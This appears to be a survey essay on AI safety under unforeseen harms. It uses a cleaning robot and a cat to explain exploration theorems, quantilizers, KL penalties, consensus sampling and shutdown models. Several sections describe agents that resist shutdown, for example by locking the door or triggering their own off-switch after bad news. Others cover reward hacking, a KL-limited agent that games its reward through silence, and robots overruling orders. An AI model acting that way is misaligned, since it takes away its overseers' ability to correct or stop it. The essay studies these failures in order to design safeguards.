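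The second of these would work well for the cleaning robot. An expert might recommend solvent in the garage and soap in the kitchen. A robot that represents only the stain can't distinguish the two situations, so the advice looks inconsistent. The robot can infer that it is missing a variable without knowing what it is. When it asks, the expert can answer "whether a cat is present".

The agent then has to fit the new variable into its beliefs about what influences what. It discards its old counts of events but keeps the relative probabilities they supported, much as reverse Bayesianism requires. The designer chooses how much probability to give to causal structures that include the new variable. If that share is 10 percent, two existing structures with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 fall to 0.54 and 0.36, and the versions of them that include the new variable get 0.06 and 0.04.

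Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems. The smaller one, in which a robot fetches coffee and may need an umbrella, has 6 variables and 4 actions, which make 256 combinations of state and action. The agent started with one variable and one action. The larger one, in which a factory makes products from two parts, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations, and the agent started with one variable and four actions. The agent learned optimal behaviour in both problems, and learned it faster than a version that discarded its old beliefs at every discovery.

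The corresponding theorem guarantees that the agent's long-run loss will not exceed the expert's tolerance for mistakes, provided that every variable matters for optimal behaviour. A more tolerant expert never mentioned the umbrella, because getting one increased the reward only slightly. That omission is reasonable when little is at stake, but the expert speaks only after the agent has performed badly, which would be too late to prevent the first serious harm. In later work on mentors, an agent can ask before it acts. Both methods depend on someone already being aware of a danger, so neither can help with one that nobody has thought of.

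### New states that start at the average

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies missing states instead of missing actions. The agent learns over *T* episodes of *H* steps each, always beginning in the same state. Its actions are fixed, but it has value estimates only for the states it is aware of. When it reaches an unknown state, it adds the state to its list and sets the state's initial value to the average over known states, which amounts to assuming that the surprise value *v*\* is close to that average.

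The guarantee rests on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition. With high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state:

$$V^*(s_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{s\in S_t}V^*(s)$$

*S*ₜ is the set of states known after *t* episodes, and *V*\* is the true value of a state under the best policy. The algorithm needs this condition because, like RMAX, it starts with overestimates and lowers them with experience. Suppose the known states are worth 10, 6 and 2, so that a new state starts at 6. If the new state is worth 4, experience will bring the estimate down, but if it is worth 9, the algorithm will never raise the estimate.

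Zhu and colleagues justify the condition with the example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet, since most places it could explore are worse than home. But a robot switched on in a flooded cellar would violate the condition as soon as it found the stairs, because they are better than where it started. The condition also protects the agent only from undervaluing good discoveries. Unknown states can still be terrible, and the algorithm will at first treat each of them as average.

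Regret is the total reward lost compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the beginning. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^4SA+H^2S\sqrt{T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions. For large *T*, four times as many episodes only double the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves and eventually approaches zero. The last term is the extra cost of starting with unknown states. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the best bounds for agents that know every state from the start. This is true of how regret grows with *T*, but the extra term is larger than the first one by a factor of √(*HS*/*A*). With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, this factor is 10. The two bounds match only if *H* is at most *A*/*S*, which requires at least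 as many actions as states.

The proof makes another strong assumption, that every action in every state has at least some minimum probability of leading to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and δ = 0.03, the minimum is about 0.46 percent per step. The agent will then reach any given state within the first √*T* = 100 episodes with probability at least 99 percent. The assumption also rules out traps, since the agent can always leave a state. But the agent can't avoid dangerous states by acting carefully, because any action may lead to one.

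Resets matter for a similar reason. Each episode begins in the same starting state whatever happened in the one before, so the agent loses at most one episode's reward to a disastrous discovery. If it needs about √*T* episodes to find everything and loses at most *H* in each, it loses at most about *H*√*T* to the search, which becomes negligible on average as *T* grows. For the cleaning robot, assuming resets means assuming that any harm it does, even losing the household's cat, is undone before the next episode.

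### Fatal discoveries

All these results measure safety, if at all, as lost reward. This is adequate when a robot is slow to find a better soap, because it can make up the loss later. If a discovery kills someone or destroys the agent, there may be no later period over which to average the loss.

The 2010 theorem defines near-optimal play by a policy's long-run average reward from the worst possible starting state. Suppose a robot can be permanently wrecked, and earns 0 forever in that state. Every policy then scores 0, because the robot might have started out wrecked, so even a policy that wrecks the robot on its first day counts as near-optimal.

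The optimism of RMAX and URMAX is dangerous too. URMAX considers an action known in a state only after taking it at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil^3+1$$

times, where *R*ₘₐₓ is the maximum reward and *T* is now the time a good policy needs to reach its average. With one state, *T* = 1, *R*ₘₐₓ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 40³ + 1 = 64,001. A robot that had just discovered solvent would go on assuming that it was the best possible action until it had used it 64,001 times, even if each use poisoned a cat and lowered the reward. The constants in such proofs are looser than a practical program would need, but any smaller number above 1 still requires the robot to repeat the harm.

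### The comparison with evolution

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that assumptions like these are common throughout the field. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world stays as it was in training, that episodes don't affect each other, and that rewards far enough in the future don't count. Methods that maximize average reward avoid the last assumption, but Lehman and colleagues point out that these methods often assume ergodicity, which rules out failures from which the agent can't recover.

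The criticism applies closely to the theorems above. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes each task slightly sooner by wearing out its motors. The damage hardly matters within one episode but accumulates over the robot's life. They also imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by size and thickness. An unfamiliar species may resemble the edible ones on both measures, but the agent would still be wise not to eat it. Starting its estimate for the new species at the average value of known mushrooms would be no safer if most of them were edible.

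Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with biological evolution, which produces organisms that often cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to a process they call diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps producing varied ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future, and unforeseen events eliminate the bad bets. Machine learning mostly follows anticipate-and-train, in which people collect the problems they can think of, train one policy on them and hope it generalizes.

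This diagnosis is convincing, but evolution is a poor model for safety. It filters by killing. Life as a whole or a particular lineage survives the unexpected, while most individuals and many species do not. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and then died out. We also notice the mussels that thrived in a new lake more readily than the species that arrived there and vanished. And evolution selects for persistence, which is different from serving anyone's purposes; the zebra mussel is a pest because it is so robust.

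Lehman and colleagues do not recommend simply copying evolution because, they say, most evolutionary algorithms converge on one kind of solution and so lack the necessary diversity. They also know of no test of whether simulated worlds of evolving creatures produce robustness to the unknown, so their case rests on analogy and natural history rather than experiments. They propose, among other things, training many different policies and eliminating those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. The failures would happen in simulation, but this process would not eliminate policies that fail only on dangers missing from every test.

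Diversity could still limit the damage from a danger that nobody foresaw. Lehman and colleagues note that companies often deploy many copies of one policy, so a rare condition can make all of them fail on the same day. If a thousand households had identical robots, the robots could all start cleaning with the first solvent to reach the shops and poison a thousand cats. With several designs, some robots might use soap instead, and the first reports of sick cats could arrive while most of the other cats were still alive.

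Another of their examples, which relies on neither evolution nor a list of dangers, is an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires. The extra fuel makes it slightly less efficient on a normal day but gives the crew more options in many kinds of emergency, including some that nobody has imagined. The airline can see this benefit without estimating *D* or *v*\*, but it needs to know which reserves are useful in most emergencies. For aircraft, that knowledge comes from long experience of flying.

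## Theorems on quantilizers and on staying close to trusted behaviour

A system can also be made more cautious by keeping its behaviour close to that of people who already do the job acceptably. If experienced cleaners rarely use solvent, a robot that keeps close to their habits will rarely use it either, even if nobody has considered the risk to the cat. Several theorems define "close" and limit how much more harm such a system can do than the people it follows.

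### The quantilizer and its cost bound

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would choose each action, and a number *q* between 0 and 1. The agent ranks actions by estimated utility, keeps the top-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to *q*, and picks among them at random in proportion to those probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the source, and as *q* approaches 0 it takes only the highest-ranked action that the source might take.

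Let *B*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Keeping a fraction *q* of the base distribution and scaling it up to 1 can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the expected cost of any harm that the utility estimate leaves out, with *c*(*a*) never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

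$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the trusted source would cause. The proof works for every non-negative *c*, so the designer doesn't have to know what the harm is and the robot doesn't have to represent it. As long as its source rarely causes the harm, a quantilizer doesn't need the utility for the unknown that Karni and Vierø's agent needed, or the *v*\* that Halpern and colleagues' agent needed.

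The quantilizer also has the highest estimated utility of any agent with this guarantee. If an agent chose some action *a* with probability greater than *B*(*a*)/*q*, a harm that only *a* causes would break the bound. Every agent that satisfies the bound for all possible costs must therefore choose each action *a* with probability at most *B*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer gets the most estimated utility within these caps because it fills them in order, starting with the action with the highest estimated utility.

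### What the bound is worth to the cat

Suppose trusted cleaners use solvent on 2 percent of stained floors and soap on the rest, and *q* is 0.1. The top tenth of the base distribution consists of all the solvent (2 percentage points) and some of the soap (8 percentage points), so the quantilizer uses solvent 20 percent of the time and soap 80 percent of the time.

| | Solvent use | Estimated utility | Expected harm to the cat | True value |
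|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cleaners | 2% | 0.704 | 0.2 | 0.504 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.740 | 2 | −1.26 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.900 | 10 | −9.1 |

The quantilizer's expected harm is exactly ten times the cleaners', so no tighter bound is possible. The robot does far less damage than a maximizer, but it is still worse than the cleaners it learned from, because it gains 0.036 in clean floors and adds 1.8 in harm. The designer can't see this, since her model contains only the second column. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable only if the original risk is negligible, so choosing *q* sensibly requires some idea of how much unnoticed harm the trusted source does.

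Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose a cap of this kind from data. They record how often a safe policy violates a stated constraint, use the records to estimate how often bolder policies would violate it, and select the boldest one that stays within the user's tolerance. In one of their tests, on designing biological molecules, moderate caution improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method requires a measured loss and assumes that the environment doesn't change. A household that logged only dirty floors would get a cap that keeps floors clean. That cap would also limit harm to the cat, but not necessarily to a tolerable level.

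### Benefits that nobody listed

The bound covers only costs, but trusted people also do good that no one has written down. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. Suppose the cleaners use solvent 2 percent of the time and soap 78 percent. The other 20 percent of the time, they leave the floor dirty and feed the cat, which is worth 1 to the household. Their average implicit reward is −10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.2 = 0, because feeding the cat offsets the harm from the solvent. A robot that ranks actions by how clean they leave the floor stops feeding the cat and uses solvent 20 percent of the time, so its average implicit reward is −2.

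If the implicit reward *I* of an action can never exceed *c*, and its average under the base distribution is at least −*k*, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[I]\;\ge\;-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

In the example, *k* = 0 and *c* = 1, so the guarantee is only that *I* averages at least −9. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, Carey proves that exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Taylor had noticed that quantilizers have a related weakness, doing badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

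Carey also ran three simulations in which the explicit reward was deliberately wrong. In one, a jumping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. In all three tasks, the agents that maximized the explicit reward exploited it, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the jumping task, at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs learned from at most a few thousand recorded attempts and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the results are weak evidence about the theorem, but they do suggest caution about using it in practice.

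### New actions and changed circumstances

The theorem assumes a fixed list of actions. If the cleaners have never used steam, its base probability is zero and the robot will never use it, even if steam is safe and removes every stain. Carey shows that any strategy that sometimes takes an action with base probability zero has no lower limit on its performance, because all the unlisted harm might be in that action. A designer could add steam to the base distribution by hand with a probability of 0.001, and the robot would then use it up to 1 percent of the time. But she would have to choose that probability without any record of trusted people using steam, so she would face the same problem as Karni and Vierø's agent, who has to pick a probability for something new.

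The bound can also fail if the list describes actions too coarsely. Suppose that cleaners always open a window when they use solvent, but the robot's list includes only "use solvent". The robot uses solvent as often as they do but keeps the window shut. This makes its solvent use more harmful than theirs, while the bound assumes that an action is equally harmful whoever takes it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) makes a similar assumption explicit and calls it fairness: the effect of an action must not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

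The protection can also be lost when circumstances change. Suppose the designer recorded the cleaners in homes without cats, where they used solvent on 30 percent of stains. A robot with *q* = 0.1 would then use solvent every time. The inequality still holds in a home with a cat, but it compares the robot with cleaners who keep using solvent 30 percent of the time even with a sick cat in the room, when real cleaners would have stopped. To keep the protection, the base distribution has to describe what trusted people would do in the present situation, and no one has records of that for a new situation.

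### Repeated decisions

A robot that cleans every day makes many choices. When the harm from each choice simply adds to the total, the bound is still 1/*q*. It loosens when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose that the fumes are dangerous only if they build up over several cleanings in a row:

| Cleanings with solvent needed for harm | Cleaners | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
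| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 in a row | 0.04% | 4% | 100 |
| 3 in a row | 0.0008% | 0.8% | 1,000 |

For *n* separate decisions, the limit is 1/*q*ⁿ. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and a dangerous recipe can consist entirely of common words. If the model quantilized each of 50 words separately with *q* = 0.1, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful, because it would allow the recipe to become 10⁵⁰ times as likely.

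The robot could instead treat a whole series of cleanings as a single action. The factor of ten then applies to every harm the series might do, including harm from combinations of cleanings, but the robot can't improve on the cleaners as much. Over 100 cleanings, cleaners who decide independently each time use solvent twice on average. A robot that quantilizes each cleaning separately uses it 20 times, and one that quantilizes the whole series uses it about 4.7 times. In a garage, where solvent is the better choice, quantilizing the whole series therefore loses most of the benefit of quantilizing each cleaning separately.

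### Base distributions from generative models

Nobody can write down the probability with which a good person would choose each possible action. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) suggests training a generative model on human behaviour instead, drawing several samples from it and keeping the best. This comes close to a quantilizer, because an action *a* can be chosen only if it appears among the *N* samples. The probability of that is at most *N* × *B*(*a*), so *N* takes the place of 1/*q*. With ten samples, the robot would use solvent 18 percent of the time.

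Jermyn argues that selecting in this way adds little to the generative model. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a human. Drawing more samples gives better actions, but they come from rarer parts of the distribution, where the model may be imitating an exceptional biologist with a dangerous idea or even a deceptive AI posing as one. The procedure also takes a lot of computing power, since finding the best action in a million requires roughly a million samples. Jermyn suspects that training a bigger model for longer would be a better use of that power.

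A reply to the post objects that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, and should instead be compared with agents that search for the best action without a human model to constrain them. It also argues that the trade-off between power and safety matters less than the chance that the training data was unsafe to begin with, and suggests that training a second model on the selected outputs could avoid most of the downside. The reply seems right about the purpose of quantilizers, but it doesn't refute Jermyn's trade-off. Another reply proposes feeding the model's best outputs back into its training, so that its standard for fairly good research gradually rises. If each round amounts to quantilizing the one before, *k* rounds give a bound of 1/*q*ᵏ relative to the original people, so the guarantee weakens with each round, as it does over repeated decisions.

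### The KL penalty

Companies that train language models use a softer kind of closeness. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to earn a reward, often from a learned model of human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

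Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response and *r* is the reward. The reference policy π_ref is often the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward. The ideal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *GARDO* (2025) uses this solution to explain this exploitation.

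In the solvent example, the odds of using solvent rather than soap are (0.02/0.98) × exp(0.2/β). The robot uses solvent 13 percent of the time if β is 0.1, 53 percent if β is 0.05 and 99.8 percent if β is 0.02. An action with zero reference probability still has zero probability, as with a quantilizer. For any other action, the only cap on how much more likely it can become depends on the rewards. With utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an action could become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

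A direct limit on the KL divergence is also weaker than a quantilizer's cap. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never exceeds a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy limited only to the same divergence could use solvent 73.5 percent of the time. The gap is much bigger for rare actions. A policy might copy its reference except in one decision in a thousand, when it does something that the reference would do once in a billion decisions. The divergence is only about 0.013 nats, but the policy takes that action a million times as often as the reference does.

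In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can exploit this gap when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, but may be no more useful than the reference. If true utility is light-tailed and unbounded, and the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the penalty makes the policy arbitrarily useful. The two reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true utility.

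The penalty has had mixed results in training experiments. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from other language models. They did not find that the penalty improved performance, so they left it out by default. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with automatic answer checkers. In one setting, training already made reward hacking (getting high scores for unintended behaviour) rarer than in the base model. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

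A penalty for diverging from a reference policy can only be as good as that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty for leaving a poor reference policy limits performance, while a weak one lets the agent exploit the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction, so hacking is sure to stay rare only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence is small. Even the size may matter less than the theory suggests. Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy should, in theory, have the same result as a weaker penalty, but in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) it produced a significantly higher true reward. In all these experiments, the researchers could recognize hacking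 because they had a separate measure of what they wanted, and none tested a harm that was missing from that measure.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The reference policy for a language model is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose the cleaners never use solvent. An imitator with limited data can't rule out solvent use, so it gives it a probability of 1 percent. This is a good imitation, since the KL divergence of the cleaners from the imitator is only 0.01. A robot that matches the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but its divergence from the cleaners is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do. Quantilizers have the same problem. With *q* = 0.1 and this imitator as the base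 distribution, the robot would use solvent 10 percent of the time.

The main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler patterns more prior probability, halving it for each extra bit of program length. The argument runs as follows:

1. For any hypothesis about how the cleaners behave, there is a longer one that says "behave like that until event *E* happens, then do whatever earns nearly the most reward".
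2. As long as *E* has never happened, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no quantity of data can favour the first over the second.
3. If the added clause takes Δ bits to write, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the first.
4. An agent that waits for *E* and then switches to chasing reward therefore pays a penalty of at most about Δ bits. It pays this once, however long it carries on afterwards.

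Δ is small if *E* and the reward are simple to describe. Suppose the robot enters a home with a parrot for the first time and Δ is 30. A lifetime budget of 21 nats would let it permanently abandon the cleaners' habits, although no cleaner would have done so. More data helps little, because although it makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

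Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation of 256 word fragments. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to score. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original Mixtral also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted towards silence, but less successfully. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85 percent with the 10-nat agent.

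A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the idea that a small budget can allow a permanent switch to simple behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is uncomputable. Still, the second step of the argument requires only two hypotheses that agree on all past data, and any learner facing something new may have many such pairs.

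Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. With the remaining probability, it lets a mentor decide. They prove that, with high probability, staying close to this imitator means staying close to the trusted people, provided that the true description of those people is among the imitator's hypotheses. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, so the proposal has not been tested experimentally.

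### Agreement among several models

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) offer a practical method based on a similar idea. They assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all *k* probabilities. If it has accepted nothing after *R* attempts, it declines to answer.

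Suppose three robots would choose solvent with probabilities of 2, 2 and 90 percent and otherwise use soap, with *s* = 2 and *R* = 3. The combined system uses solvent 3.3 percent of the time and soap 88.2 percent, and does nothing the remaining 8.5 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If solvent is unsafe, the bound here is 6 percent. The bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so, as with a quantilizer, nobody has to specify which outputs are unsafe.

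The method requires safe models to agree often, but the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap so little that the system rarely answers. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time and leaves out harm that builds up over several interactions. It also protects only against dangers that some of the models avoid, so it would not stop the three robots from agreeing on the solvent if they had all learned from cleaners who had never encountered a cat.

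## Game and decision models of shutdown and correction

If the robot starts using solvent, the household may still be able to stop it when the cat begins to look ill. A person can press an off switch without having listed the harm in advance, or even knowing its cause. But a robot that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to keep people away from the switch, since it can't clean floors once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite such reasons to resist.

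### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator or control the guard, so Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to detonation.

Soares and colleagues analyse this idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action *a*₁, makes an observation *o* from a finite set *O*, and takes a second action *a*₂. The designer marks some of the observations as Press, which means that someone has pressed the shutdown button. She also supplies two utility functions: *U*_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and *U*_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes

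$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

with the compensating term

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid o\notin\text{Press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid o\in\text{Press};a_1]$$

This term raises or lowers the value of the Press case until it equals what the agent expects if nobody presses.

Suppose the cleaning robot assigns an expected value of 0.9 to using solvent and 0 to shutting down. If it leaves the kitchen door open, the owner will press the button with probability 0.5. Locking the door reduces this probability to 0.1 but subtracts 0.1 from the value the robot obtains.

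| | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Without *f* | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71 |
| With *f* | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The compensating term makes the robot leave the door open instead of locking it. The robot also shuts down if the owner presses the button, because *f* doesn't depend on the second action. A fixed bonus for shutting down would be much less reliable. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the button press if the bonus is too low, and to cause it if the bonus is too high, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

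They also found two serious faults in utility indifference. First, the agent may arrange its own shutdown after bad news, because before the observation it behaves exactly like a *U*_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but building a small arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10, because heads is then certain whenever the button stays unpressed. Second, the agent won't accept even a tiny loss of *U*_N to make the machines it builds or programs obey the shutdown button, however strongly *U*_S penalizes machines that keep running.

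### Events the designer has to name

The designer has to specify which observations count as Press and which final actions count as shutting down, but she doesn't have to name the cat, the fumes or any other reason for pressing the button. Soares and colleagues point out that defining shutdown is also hard. An agent constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its machinery at once. Similarly, a designer who has never heard of solvent fumes might write a *U*_S that rewards the robot for switching off with an open bottle in its hand.

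The compensating term doesn't cover a correction outside Press. Suppose the owner ignores the button and unplugs the robot, with the same probabilities as before, and the designer has not marked this as Press. The top row of the table then applies (0.45 against 0.71), and a robot that foresees losing power locks the door. If the owner instead shouts that the cat is ill, the robot treats the shout as an ordinary observation and goes on maximizing a *U*_N that doesn't include cats. If the shout isn't in *O* at all, the model doesn't determine what the robot does.

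The designer could count every unfamiliar observation as Press. The robot would then stop when something strange happened, which would often be sensible. But it would still choose its first action as if nothing strange could happen, so the possibility of a surprise would never make it choose soap over solvent.

### The off-switch game

Indifference at best removes a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot a positive reason to accept correction. Its goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide. If *u* is the value of the action to the human, the payoffs are:

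| | Human switches robot off | Human lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | *u* |
| Robot acts at once | *u* | *u* |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose *u* is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. A rational human who knows *u* allows the action when it is 1 and stops it when it is −1, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot gains 0.4 by waiting, which is exactly the expected loss that the human prevents. In general, the gain over the robot's next best option is

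$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[u\mid u>0]\,P(u>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-u\mid u<0]\,P(u<0)\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *u* could be above or below zero.

Human mistakes reduce the gain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever *u* is, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they accept that some people should not have an off switch. For example, a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car has little idea what the car should do, and the car's own uncertainty about it is fairly low. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch working only if it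 is uncertain what the human wants.

### When the human cannot judge the outcome

A rational human in this game knows *u*, but an owner who has never heard of solvent fumes may reason perfectly and still approve the solvent, whose true value is −9.1. The result depends on who is unaware of the danger.

If neither the owner nor the robot knows about the fumes, the robot's model assigns solvent a utility of 1 or 0, never a negative one. The robot expects a utility of 0.9 whether it waits or acts, so Δ is 0 and it has no reason to ask. If it asks anyway, the owner expects a clean floor and agrees. Nobody uses the off switch before the cat is ill, even though the switch works.

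Asking can make matters worse when the robot knows about a consequence that the owner is unaware of. Suppose the robot knows that solvent will poison the cat but is unsure whether the household would mind. It gives equal probability to values of 0.9 and −9.1, so acting has an expected value of −4.1. Since the robot assumes that the owner understands the consequences, it values waiting at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and asks. The owner agrees, and the robot concludes that the household wouldn't mind the cat's death. A robot that knew the owner was unaware of the danger would learn nothing from this approval, so it would value waiting at −4.1 and switch itself off. Warning the owner would be better still, but the game doesn't allow this because the robot can announce only its action.

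A robot that allows for the owner's ignorance may overrule the owner. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. Even if the human is rational and both want the same thing, the AI may do best by avoiding shutdown, and some measures expected to reduce this behavior can increase it. The players in this model know the possible states but not which one is true. Unawareness makes the problem harder because the robot must also judge what the owner has never thought of.

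If only the robot is unaware, the owner can save the cat, provided the robot waits. But the robot again sees no benefit in waiting, so it acts at once if delay lowers the payoff by even 0.01. A catch-all for unlisted outcomes can make it wait. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.05 to some unlisted outcome worth −10. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.355, while waiting is worth 0.855, because the robot expects the owner to prevent the unlisted harm. Unlike the governor in the cobra example, the robot doesn't need an accurate value for the unlisted outcome. With a delay penalty of 0.01, any value below −0.2 would lead it to ask. The catch-all doesn't help if the owner is unaware too, because the owner then agrees to the action and the robot wrongly infers that nothing unlisted is wrong.

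### Orders that the robot's model cannot explain

When a human stops a robot or changes its orders, the robot has to work out why. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when the robot's model doesn't include the reason. At each step of their simulations, a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its ten features. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives a bad order, more often when little is at stake. The robot estimates the weights that make the past orders most likely, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if the human ordered another.

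With the correct features, such a robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to ignore the human's mistakes. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, it became less obedient than it should have been, and its disobedience could do more harm than good. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

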